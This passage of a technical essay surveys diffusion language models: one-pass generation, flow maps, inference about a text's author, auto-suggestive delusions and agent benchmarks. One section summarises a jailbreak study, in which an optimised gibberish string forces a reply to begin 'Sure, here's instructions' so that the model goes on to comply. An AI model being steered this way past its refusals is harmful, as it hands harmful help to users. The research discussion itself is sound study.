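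To write varied text in one pass, a model needs a source of randomness that all positions share. In the example of the two cities, suppose a program draws one random number between 0 and 1 and gives it to the network. If the number is below 0.5, the first position returns "New" and the second returns "York". Otherwise they return "Los" and "Angeles". The positions always agree because they use the same number. If each position used a separate draw, the output could be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

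A masked model has no random input to determine which text it produces, since its starting canvas is always the same row of masks. Uniform diffusion starts with random tokens, which could in principle play this role. *Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed rule for turning one text into another can produce every possible distribution. With four equally likely starting texts, for example, a rule can give a result a probability of 1/4 or 1/2 but never 1/3. A close approximation is still possible, because DiffusionGemma has about 262,000²⁵⁶ starting canvases. The more practical obstacle is that a fully random canvas has no connection to the training text, so the network learns to ignore it.

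Continuous diffusion gets around this by moving in many small steps. Write 1 for "New" and "York", and −1 for "Los" and "Angeles". The two cities are then the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a run might start from the random numbers (0.9, −0.4). At first the network's best prediction is the average of the two cities, (0, 0). As the noise level falls, the best prediction leans towards New York if the sum of the two numbers is positive, and towards Los Angeles if it is negative. Each step moves both numbers in that direction, so the sum never changes sign. The whole run follows a simple rule:

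$$\text{New York if }\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2>0,\qquad\text{Los Angeles if }\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2<0,$$

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the starting numbers. Here the sum is 0.5, so the text is "New York", even though the second number on its own is closer to "Angeles". Both cities have a probability of 0.5, and "New Angeles" never appears.

Like a masked model, the network still makes a separate prediction for each position. But the sampler uses these predictions to choose the direction it moves in and never draws tokens from them.

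### Compressing the run

The run needs small steps because the direction keeps changing. If the sampler took one big step in the first direction, it would end at (0, 0), halfway between the cities. A flow map avoids this by learning where the run will end up. If X_{s,t}(x) is the point that a run starting from x at time s reaches at time t, then

$$X_{u,t}\big(X_{s,u}(x)\big)=X_{s,t}(x),$$

which means that one long jump must land in the same place as two shorter ones. Lee and colleagues first train an ordinary continuous model, which supplies the correct direction for very short jumps. They then train a second network to make its long jumps agree with its pairs of shorter ones, until it can jump from noise to text in one pass.

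An autoregressive model can also act as the teacher, because a program can draw all its random numbers before it writes the first word. Kim, Doucet and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Straight Flow*, draw a random number ξ for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The model then writes

$$y_i=\arg\max_v\big[\log p(v\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})+\xi_{i,v}\big].$$

If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. In the toy model from the beginning, suppose the numbers are 0.2 for "cat", 1.1 for "mouse", 1.5 for "slept" and 0.3 for "ate". The second word is "mouse", because its score of log 0.4 + 1.1 = 0.18 is higher than the −0.31 for "cat". The third is "ate", which scores 0.19 after "mouse", while "slept" scores −0.80. These numbers always give "the mouse ate", so the noise determines the whole text in advance.

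Kim and colleagues prove that the straight lines connecting each noise vector to its text never cross. Any point on a line therefore determines the text at its end, and a perfect network could predict that text from the start. Ordinary training pairs noise and text at random, so the lines cross and the network can only predict an average.

Learning the mapping is the hard part. If the second word had been "cat", the same numbers would have made "slept" the third word. To get the third word right, the student also has to use the noise at the second position, and it has to compute the whole chain of dependencies in one pass.

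### How good is the text?

The table compares small models trained on the same web texts. It gives the perplexity of their output under GPT-2 Large. For the masked and flow map models, the last column shows results before distillation.

| Model | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 1,024 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | 1,261 | 877 | 340 | 105 |
| Flow map (Lee and colleagues) | 168 | 133 | 111 | 62 |
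| Gumbel Straight Flow | 115 | 106 | 100 | – |
| Autoregressive teacher of Gumbel Straight Flow | – | – | – | 46.5 |

Even after distillation, the masked model's one-pass output is a jumble of unrelated words. The continuous models do much better, but text with a perplexity near 100 can still contain a lot of nonsense. One of Lee and colleagues' one-pass samples, with a perplexity of 95, contains the words "officials have power that two men were killed in the world", although they call their one-pass text coherent.

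Predictable text also gets a better perplexity score. *Continuous diffusion language models* warns that developers can improve the score by making text less varied, and that papers often fail to account for this. With an improved sampler, Li and Xu lowered the perplexity of ELF-B, another continuous model, to 21 in 32 passes. That is less than half the perplexity of the autoregressive teacher in the table, but I don't take it as evidence that ELF-B writes better.

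Kim and colleagues also use a measure that is harder to game. It compares how GPT-2 Large would have to change to fit generated text with how it would have to change to fit real text, and lower scores are better. Their model scores 0.94 with one pass, 0.74 with two and 0.73 with four, while the teacher scores 0.24. Going from two passes to four barely helps, and most of the gap between the model and the teacher remains.

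Sudoku gives a clearer result, because a grid is either valid or not. When Lee and colleagues had their model generate complete grids, 9% were valid after one pass, 57% after two, 80% after four and 95% after 1,024. The distilled masked model produced almost no valid grids in four passes or fewer. The largest improvement came with the second pass, which is the first to condition on the model's own output, but the second pass also doubles the computation.

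Text generated in one pass comes closer to the autoregressive teacher's quality when the input narrows down the answer. Kim and colleagues tested one-sentence summaries of news articles with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one. Their model scored 29.5 in one pass and 31.2 in two, while its teacher scored 34.1. ELF, which was not distilled, scored 23.0 in one pass, 27.6 in two and 36.0 in 64.

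### What remains of self-conditioning

A model that generates a passage in one pass fully escapes conditioning on its own output within that passage. Its only inputs are the prompt and random noise, so no early mistake can affect a later step.

With more passes, this is no longer true. The model in *ELF* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) converts vectors to words only in the last step, but until then it builds on its own earlier vectors, like other continuous models. The sampler in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) adds fresh noise to ELF's vectors at every step, so the starting noise alone no longer determines the text.

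A distilled model may also reproduce the effects of self-conditioning without conditioning on its own output. Suppose an autoregressive teacher sometimes answers a question wrongly and then defends the answer. A perfect student would produce the wrong answer and its defence in one step, as often as the teacher does. Lee and colleagues also trained a flow map without a teacher, but its one-pass perplexity on news sentences was 160, compared with 119 for the distilled version. That network still learns its long jumps from its own shorter ones.

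These models write passages of a fixed length. To produce a longer text, a program would have to chain passages together, as DiffusionGemma's does with its canvases, and the model would again be conditioning on its own output. Kim and colleagues tested continuation by giving the model 50 tokens of real text and having it write the next 50. Because the opening was real, the test doesn't measure how errors would carry over from one passage to the next.

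### Scoring a complete text

Energy-based models start from the other end, with a finished text. They assign it a single number, the energy, and a lower energy means a higher probability:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}.$$

The score covers all the words together, so the model can give "New Angeles" a high energy even if each word is plausible by itself. If a user supplies the text, the model scores it without conditioning on any of its own output. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, but a program would have to sum over every possible text to calculate it. Xu and colleagues put the number of possible texts in their experiments at around 50,000¹⁰²⁴. Comparing two texts doesn't require Z, since it cancels out.

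However, scoring a text doesn't produce one. A common method is to start with a draft, change a few tokens, and keep or reject the change depending on the energy. Each draft is the input for the next edit, so the search conditions on its own output.

A program can also generate many drafts and choose among them. Gu and colleagues did this by sampling 100 plans for each sentence, translating all of them in parallel and having the autoregressive teacher pick the best result. This raised the English–German score from 17.7 to 19.2. Xu and colleagues point out that picking winners in this way reduces variety. Their own method chooses at random, and when an autoregressive model does the scoring, each draft has the weight

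$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{AR}}(x)}{p_{\text{diffusion}}(x\mid\text{canvas})}.$$

In the example of the two cities, a real city has a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 and a nonsense name has a weight of 0. With ten drafts, the chance that none of them contains a real city is only 1 in 1,024. But choosing among drafts doesn't work for long texts written in one step. For the text with 128 city names, a draft gets every name right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so no feasible number of drafts would include a correct one. Xu and colleagues instead choose among drafts at every denoising step, and the next step builds on the chosen draft. With the same number of steps, this improved the perplexity of generated text by up to 49%.

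A related 2026 approach by Fang and colleagues, in *Continuous diffusion language models*, uses speculative decoding, in which one model drafts several tokens and an autoregressive model checks them all in one pass. The check removes errors caused by drawing tokens independently, but it does so by conditioning each token on the drafted tokens before it. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, speculative decoding usually yields 3 to 6 tokens per pass from a draft of 8, and when a model drafts in parallel, the later tokens fail the check more often.

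Selection can avoid self-conditioning if the check doesn't involve a language model. Most kinds of writing can't be checked by a short program, but a Sudoku grid can, so a one-pass generator never has to take its own grids as input. At a success rate of 9%, it needs about 11 attempts per valid grid, which Lee and colleagues calculate is still about 7.6 times faster than filling the 81 cells one at a time.

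## Does a parallel model still act out a simulated author?

In theory, a parallel model still acts out a simulated author. A model's inference about who wrote a text depends on which words are visible, regardless of the order in which they were added. Drawing many words at once weakens the influence of this inference, but only by getting the probabilities of whole texts wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly on a diffusion model, so much of the case rests on arithmetic and on studies of related questions.

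### Prediction as inference about the writer

A program that predicts human writing does better if it can infer who is writing. For example, after two misspelled words, a third becomes more likely. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) traces a broader version of this idea to the writer janus, who described pretrained language models as simulators in 2022. In this view, the model can continue a text as any of the characters in its training data and has no identity of its own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the model maintains a distribution over characters, which narrows as the dialogue goes on, instead of picking one character at the start.

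Hubinger and colleagues rely on the same inference for their safety strategy, but they find it implausible that a capable model simulates only one person at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so the model also has to represent other people, events and even how the training text was collected. In this section, "author" means all the hidden influences on the text.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to chat assistants. Pretraining teaches the model many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of their examples, an attack, researchers search for a near-gibberish string that makes a model begin its reply with "Sure, here's instructions". After such an opening, the most likely Assistant is one that complies with the request, so the model goes on to comply. They leave open how much of an assistant's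 behaviour its character explains.

Simulating an author doesn't require writing from left to right. A masked model also learns from human text, and the words on both sides of a gap are evidence about who wrote them.

### Two possible authors

Suppose author H writes 90% of all texts and author S writes 10%. Each token is either B or something else. H writes B with probability 0.1 and S with probability 0.8, independently at every position. Before any token is visible, the probability of B is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. If the sampler draws a B, then

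$$P(S\mid B)=\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.17}=0.47,\qquad P(\text{another }B\mid B)=0.47\times0.8+0.53\times0.1=0.43.$$

One chance draw raised the probability of S from 10% to 47%, and the probability of another B from 17% to 43%. The calculation doesn't use the token's position, so it gives the same result if the sampler fills the last position first.

With exact conditional probabilities, this update gives "BB" its true probability of 0.17 × 0.43 = 7.3%.

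If the sampler draws both tokens in the same step, neither affects the other, and "BB" has a probability of 0.17², or 2.9%. The difference grows with the length of the text. The table shows the results for ten tokens.

| Number of Bs in the text | One token per step | All ten in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 83.7% | 76.6% |
| 3 or 4 | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| 5 or more | 10.1% | 1.7% |

S is the more likely author only of texts with at least five Bs. Drawing all the tokens at once almost eliminates these texts and more than triples the share of texts that fall between the two styles. The model will still infer an author from these ten tokens in its next pass.

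*Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that independent draws may be acceptable for distant tokens and cause problems mainly for nearby ones, such as the parts of a word. A shared author is an exception, because two tokens at opposite ends of a canvas give as much information about the author as two neighbours do. But each token in the example carries only about 0.06 bits of information about another, while one half of a city name carries 1 bit about the other half.

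DiffusionGemma's entropy rule would mostly prevent this error. Each token here has an entropy of 0.46 nats, which stays well above the 0.1 budget at the temperatures the sampler usually reaches. The sampler would therefore accept one token at a time. Once it accepted B, S would become more likely, as in an autoregressive model.

### Observing an action and choosing one

Inferring an author from a sampled word does more harm when the author knew something the model doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

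As a predictor, the model works well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 at random, reads its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty. The right probability is still one half:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)=\tfrac12,$$

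where a is the chosen box and θ is the prize's location. The notation do(a) marks an intervention, here a choice made without knowing θ, which is therefore no evidence about where the prize was. Bengio and colleagues treat the Scientist AI's published answers in the same way.

The mistake can persist even when the model gets feedback. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates the expert picks machine 3 and gets nothing.

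| How the model treats its own choice | Chance that machine 3 is best, before | After choosing it | After it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the expert's choice | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 20% | 20% | 8% |

In the first row, the model loses and still raises its estimate of machine 3. In the simulated runs that Ortega and colleagues show, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs where it treated the choices as evidence, and on the best machine in all three where it treated them as interventions.

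*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls such mistakes auto-suggestive delusions. In its example, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in print usually have a reason to, so the model then treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and bases later text on its own guess.

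How much this matters depends on what else the model can read. Ortega and colleagues expect little difference between the two treatments when outside information nearly determines the answer. For example, a model with the paper's title page in its prompt doesn't need to infer the author from its own guess.

### Would drawing in parallel help?

With authors H and S, the intervention rule keeps the probability of S at 10% after the model samples a B. The next B therefore still has a probability of 17%, and "BB" has a probability of 2.9%, the same as for two independent draws. Drawing tokens in one step thus has the same effect here as treating each as an intervention.

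Drawing words independently also discards too much in real text. Under the rule of Ortega and colleagues, the word after "New" still depends on "New", but "New" doesn't change the estimate of the hidden factors. Independent draws ignore every connection between the words, so they can also produce "New Angeles".

Drawing in parallel does not solve the two-box problem either. The expert in the records always wins, so a masked model trained on them gives "prize" a probability of 1 before anyone has chosen a box. If it draws the box and the result in the same step, neither draw is conditioned on the other, and the text still reports a prize every time. The model predicts an informed expert's record, which is a poor guide to what will happen to an uninformed imitator.

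### Expecting to play badly

Douglas and colleagues also describe a mistake in which the hidden factor is the player's own skill. In their example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, choosing hearts first wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and someone then asks it for a winner's moves.

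Random players who start with diamonds win a quarter of the time, and those who start with hearts win half the time. Two thirds of the winners started with hearts, so the model picks hearts with probability 2/3. But the model would play perfectly after an opening diamond, because the only winning sequence from there is two more diamonds. It picks its opening as if a worse player would finish the game. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

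A masked model can settle the ending first, but it doesn't avoid this if its draws are fair. Three diamonds make up a third of the winning games in the records, so the model writes them a third of the time, whatever order it fills in the text.

The order does matter if the sampler always takes the most likely card. If it fills the cards from left to right, it starts with hearts and wins half its games. If it fills the last card first, it picks diamonds, with probability 2/3. The middle card is then diamonds with probability 3/4, and given both, the first card is diamonds with probability 2/3, so the sampler picks diamonds each time and wins every game.

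This apparent planning, in which the sampler fills in an ending and then an opening that leads to it, depends on a lucky order. All three positions are equally certain at the start, so a sampler that fills the most certain one first could just as well begin with the first card and choose hearts. An autoregressive model could also find the winning game by comparing the probabilities of complete sequences, since three diamonds are twice as likely as any other winner.

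Existing diffusion models let later text shape earlier text, as when DiffusionGemma settles a program's main loop before the variables above it. *Diffusion In Diffusion* (2026) tries to restore some of this ability to models that write block by block by having them revise a complete draft. It reports better coherence, but its main measure is the perplexity of the generated text, which doesn't test whether the model planned anything.

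An autoregressive model's topic can also be fixed before it writes the first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food", to the pretrained and assistant-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each version. The assistant's answers clustered on fewer topics for every prompt. When the researchers made the assistant begin with a different topic, its later predictions became less certain, which suggests that the original topic was already fixed.

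### Can revision change the author?

Unlike an autoregressive model, a model that can revise its tokens can undo an accidental inference if it does so early enough. If a B is the only visible token and the sampler remasks it, the probability of S falls from 47% back to 10%, and the run continues as if the B had never been drawn.

Changing the simulated author gets harder as the text fills up. If eight of ten tokens are B and the sampler remasks one of the Bs, the other nine still make S more than 99.9% certain. The model predicts another B with probability 0.8, and the author stays the same. To get from a text by S to one by H, the sampler would have to remask many tokens together or pass through texts that neither author is likely to write. Text in finished canvases can't change, so it remains evidence of the author while the model generates the rest of the answer.

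If the probabilities are exact, revision also leaves S as the author of 10% of texts in the long run, even though individual runs may switch authors.

The same reasoning suggests that a diffusion model could revise a reply that starts with "Sure" into a refusal once the rest of the canvas makes a refusal more likely. But a compliant sentence in the middle of the canvas could also make a refusal at the beginning less likely. Neither prediction is backed by experiments.

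### Training on the model's own output

Pretraining never gives a model a reason to treat its own words differently from other people's, but later training can. Douglas and colleagues prove that if a model repeatedly retrains on its own actions and their results, auto-suggestive delusions disappear and its play approaches the best possible. In the card game, the odds of opening with diamonds are 1 to 2 after the model learns from the random players, then double with each retraining to 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. In their experiments with small autoregressive models in simple games, both problems also shrank.

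The results have to come from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text simply ends up in its next training set, retraining will confirm its delusions.

Reinforcement learning supplies such outside feedback, so it should help with these mistakes in diffusion models as well as autoregressive ones. Neither the DiffusionGemma Team nor Ni and colleagues, who used it on LLaDA, measured whether it does.

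ProSeCo, a training method for diffusion models, is even closer to the remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose, in which a model acts, reads its own action and then learns what the expert would have done. Schiff and colleagues use it to train a model to correct its own drafts of human texts. The words the model fills in depend only on the words that were visible, so they carry no further information about the human author. A network that could recognise them as its own would learn to ignore them as evidence about the author. However, the model's own words are not labelled, and Schiff and colleagues measured accuracy and text quality, not inferences about authors.

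Autoregressive models learn to recognise their own text to some extent. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five assistant models read their own and other models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of their next-token predictions. Each model was most certain about the next token when reading its own answers. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-70B and assistants with only about 2 billion parameters showed almost no such difference.

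They also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The effect appeared when the model learned from example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning then made it somewhat stronger. Models can also report authorship when asked. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that a model claimed its own text with probability 0.85 to 0.88 and human text with probability near zero.

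Recognising its own text could help a model avoid mistaking its guesses for evidence, but greater certainty could also make it stick to a bad start. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger, and none of them tested diffusion models.

### Evidence from diffusion models

The closest evidence concerns traits that usually go with an author, such as tone and formality. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked when such traits appear during denoising, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. In MDLM, topic features reached half their final strength 2% of the way through a run, while sentiment features took until 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the run. In Dream, all three traits appeared only in the last quarter.

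Some models settle parts of the writer's voice long before they settle most of the words, which leaves little time to revise the voice. But Zhou and colleagues averaged over many texts and counted only increases in a feature's activity, so their figures don't show how often a run starts in one voice and ends in another.

Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a model's own words set the tone for the rest of its text. In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, they changed only the order in which LLaDA accepts its predictions. At each step, their program deletes each predicted word from the draft in turn and measures how far a sentiment score drops. It then accepts the word with the best combination of a large drop and high confidence.

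Increasing the weight on the drop raised the finished text's score for the chosen sentiment but made the text less fluent. Steering for subjectivity produced the same pattern, as did steering Dream for sentiment. The sampler accepts one token per step and eventually fills every position, so the order can matter only because later predictions depend on the words already accepted. Part of the gain may come from the early words themselves, since some of them would have changed if the sampler had accepted them later. The rest would have to come from their influence on other words. Author inference predicts this influence, but simpler associations between words could have the same effect.

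Comparing finished texts is less informative, because a text could match human averages and still switch simulated authors halfway through. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım, 2025) used 2,000 samples to compare LLaDA's writing with that of LLaMA, an autoregressive model. LLaDA's was closer to human text in how predictable its words were and in how much that predictability varied.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured changes of character in autoregressive models by tracking a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. In conversations with a simulated user, Qwen 3 32B stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when the subject was emotional problems or AI's awareness of itself. The user's messages also influenced those conversations, so the drift can't be attributed to the model's own words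 alone.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found that some drifted while others hardly changed. A different model had written the session transcripts, so the benchmark doesn't show how far each model would drift after reading only its own output.

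## How do diffusion models behave when used as agents?

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model reads a task and writes an action, such as a web search or a command to open a drawer. A program carries out the action and adds both the action and its result to the text, and the model reads all of this before it chooses again. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, write the loop as

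$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u,\,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1}),$$

where u is the task, a₁ to a_{t−1} are the model's earlier actions, o₁ to o_{t−1} are the results, and π_θ is the model's distribution over possible actions.

The formula is the same for every kind of model. Even a generator that wrote each action in a single pass would condition on its own output from the second turn on, because its first action would be part of the input. The results it gets back would also depend on its earlier actions, just as an agent that searches for the wrong person gets pages about that person.

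Unlike denoising, the agent loop brings in information from outside the model, which can expose a mistake that the model would not have found by rereading its own draft. But some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone the way a sampler can remask a word. DiffusionGemma also can't revise its earlier turns or its finished canvases.

### Repeated actions and broken tool calls

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues compared four diffusion models with two autoregressive models of similar size. The diffusion models were LLaDA, Dream, Fast-dLLM v2 (which writes in blocks) and dLLM-Var (which can vary the length of its output). None of the models had extra training for the tasks.

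One benchmark, AgentBoard, gave the models up to 30 turns in simulated worlds to do household chores, run science experiments or move objects around a grid. The other, BFCL, tested whether they could call software tools with the right arguments in a strict format. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Way of writing | AgentBoard tasks completed | AgentBoard progress | BFCL overall | BFCL tasks with several turns |
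|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Autoregressive | 45.0 | 62.1 | 57.8 | 12.5 |
| Ministral-8B | Autoregressive | 31.8 | 54.9 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 7.5 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 3.4 | 8.7 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | Diffusion | 3.1 | 8.9 | 15.0 | 0 |
| dLLM-Var 8B | Diffusion | 2.0 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 0 |

The overall BFCL scores make some of the diffusion models look better at calling tools than they are, because part of the test gives credit for not calling a tool when none is relevant. Fast-dLLM v2 scored 99% on that part and almost zero on everything else.

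In the simulated worlds, the diffusion models often repeated a failed action three or more times in a row, much more often than the autoregressive models did. Self-conditioning could cause these loops, since each repetition in the history may make another more likely, much as DiffusionGemma sometimes gets stuck repeating "the the the". But a weak model might also repeat an action because it can't generate a better one. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by editing the history and checking whether the next action changes. Sinha and colleagues did this by planting errors, but only in autoregressive models.

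Lu and colleagues blame parallel decoding, which they say weakens the dependence of later decisions on earlier ones. This plausibly explains malformed tool calls, because tokens generated at the same time have to be consistent with each other. It explains the repeated actions less well, because the failed attempts are already finished text when the model generates its next action, and both diffusion and autoregressive models can condition on them.

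The sampler makes some difference. A method that delays uncertain tokens raised Fast-dLLM v2's success on household tasks from 3.3% to 10.4%, though the autoregressive Qwen3-8B reached 76.1%. Repairing the format of tool calls helped little. With three automatic repair methods combined, 21% of outputs became syntactically valid, but only 14% were correct calls.

The diffusion models did better as assistants to an autoregressive agent. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B completed 28.4% of the AgentBoard tasks when it could read only its most recent steps, 34.9% when a second copy of Qwen3-8B summarised the earlier steps for it, and 40.5% when LLaDA wrote the summaries. LLaDA and Dream were also fairly good at picking relevant tools from a long list. As monitors that decided when a stuck agent should give up, diffusion models stopped fewer runs that were still making progress.

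Lu and colleagues call these roles "non-causal", but the summariser also works in a loop, updating its previous summary every five steps. LLaDA's success in that role suggests that a diffusion model can reread its own output without failing.

### The same training for both kinds of model

A month later, the Huawei study *DLLM Agent* reported a more favourable result. Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, each with 7 billion parameters, on the same records of agents at work. They put both models into the same research system, where a planner divides up a question and other agents search the web. They tested them on 110 questions from BrowseComp-zh, a set of Chinese questions that require a lot of browsing.

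| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Turns per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Runs with an explicit overall plan | 38% | 62% |
| Runs with at least one unreadable action | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 59% | 66% |

The diffusion agent was more than 30% faster on average. It took only about 12% fewer turns, so much of the saving must come from writing each turn faster. On questions that both agents answered correctly, the autoregressive agent had to correct a conflict with its earlier conclusions an average of 11 times, compared with twice for the diffusion agent. Zhen and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model considers all the conditions in a question before it commits to a candidate. But each agent answered only 17 questions correctly, so the comparison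 of corrections covers at most 17 questions.

Each agent did better on a different type of question. When each fact led to the next, the autoregressive agent got 20% right and the diffusion agent 10%. When the answer had to meet several independent conditions, the autoregressive agent got 12% right and the diffusion agent 24%. These differences amount to only about four questions in the first case and three in the second.

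The diffusion agent still got stuck at times. In one run it correctly identified a song and its singer, then made a series of faulty tool calls while looking up the singer's student and looped until it ran out of context.

The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of diffusion, because the diffusion model was trained partly on an ordinary next-token loss, at half the weight of the denoising loss. The training records came from autoregressive agents, so the model still learns from turns written by another system and then conditions on its own earlier turns at inference. Zhen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to tasks with hundreds of turns, and that an agent that settles on a plan early may explore too little.

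### Why the two studies disagree

Training is probably the main reason. Lu and colleagues used general-purpose models as released, while Zhen and colleagues trained theirs on the format and the task. *DiffuPlan* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) shows how much training can matter within a single model, LLaDA 2.0-mini, which had to answer questions that need several searches and revise its plan along the way. With prompting alone, it scored 29.3 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on another model's search records raised this to 53.1, and reinforcement learning raised it to 59.0.

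After training, a diffusion agent can also outperform an autoregressive one. In *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the diffusion model SDAR-8B and the autoregressive model Qwen3-8B to use chemistry software, and the diffusion agent did about 20% better overall. The team kept only training records in which the final answer and every tool call were correct, so the model had good examples of the strict formats that the untrained models got wrong.

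The underlying models differ in quality too. Dream started from Qwen2.5, an older model than the Qwen3-8B it competed against. The tasks also favour different skills. A household robot must keep track of which drawers it has already opened, so its steps depend on one another, and Zhen and colleagues' diffusion agent was weaker on similar chains of steps. A chemistry tool call has several parts that must fit together, which may be easier for a model that can fill them in any order. No study has varied training, model quality and task separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

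Some systems use the ability to generate tokens in any order to act sooner. *Metacognitive Decoding* (2026) describes DLLM-Searcher, which completes the tool call first so that the search can run while the model is still writing its reasoning. This saves time, but reasoning written after the call can't have influenced it.

### Revising a plan between turns

Most diffusion agents can revise text only within a turn. DiffuPlan also lets the model revise its plan in later turns. The agent first writes a list of numbered subquestions, with placeholders for answers it doesn't have yet. After a search, it can trigger an edit to fill in a placeholder or rewrite the remaining steps. The program masks that part of the plan, and the model generates it again, conditioned on the search results that come after it in the text. A mask can split into two, so the new version can be longer.

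Zhou and colleagues compared this with the usual method, in which the agent leaves the old plan in place and adds a new one at the end. They used each method to train both LLaDA 2.0-mini and Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model that LLaDA 2.0-mini was made from. The table gives average F1 scores on four sets of questions.

| Model | New plan added at the end | Old plan edited in place | Gain |
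|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 2.0-mini (diffusion) | 47.80 | 50.24 | 2.44 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 (autoregressive) | 49.54 | 50.01 | 0.47 |

Editing in place moves the diffusion model from slightly behind its autoregressive source to slightly ahead. The diffusion model gained 0.2 points on questions where the ordinary agent generated no request to change its plan, and 7.1 points where it generated a request to rewrite the remaining steps. This suggests that the benefit comes from the revision and not just from shorter text.

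The agent can therefore take back an earlier intention, which an ordinary agent can only contradict. But its past searches and their results stay in the history, and each new plan depends on them. This kind of revision doesn't require diffusion, because the autoregressive model could also write a replacement plan from left to right for the program to insert. The advantage of diffusion here is about two points, in one pair of models.

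### One set of weights, two ways of writing

DiffusionGemma allows a closer comparison because the same weights can run in diffusion or autoregressive mode. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives scores for both modes and for the original Gemma 4 on Tau2, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. All three reasoned before answering.

| Tau2 tasks | DiffusionGemma, diffusion mode | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive mode | Original Gemma 4 |
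|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Airline | 69.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Telecom | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |

On average, the diffusion mode scores 12 points below Gemma 4, and switching to autoregressive mode recovers about 4 of those points. So roughly a third of the gap comes from how the model generates text, and the rest from changes to the weights during retraining. Scores of 71.5 and 69.0 are still those of competent agents, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that diffusion makes a model unable to act over several turns.

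Without the reasoning stage, the gap between the modes shrank to 3.5 points in retail, 1 point in airline and zero in telecom. The diffusion mode's telecom score was 32.0 without reasoning and lower with it. Some of the loss may therefore arise while the model writes its long reasoning, before it acts.

The two modes use the same weights, so differences in knowledge can't explain the gap between them. But the modes differ in several ways at once, including the number of tokens per pass, the sampling temperature and whether the model can read later words. The model's training history also somewhat favours the autoregressive mode, as it did in the earlier mathematics and programming tests.

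The comparison is even weaker evidence about self-conditioning across turns, because both modes feed every earlier turn back into the model. Suppose a retail task takes ten turns and any error ruins it. A success rate of 96.7% per turn would then give a score of 71.5, and 97.2% would give 75.4. A difference of half a percentage point per turn is enough to produce the whole gap, even if past errors have no effect on later turns.

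### Being a poor agent and having no goals

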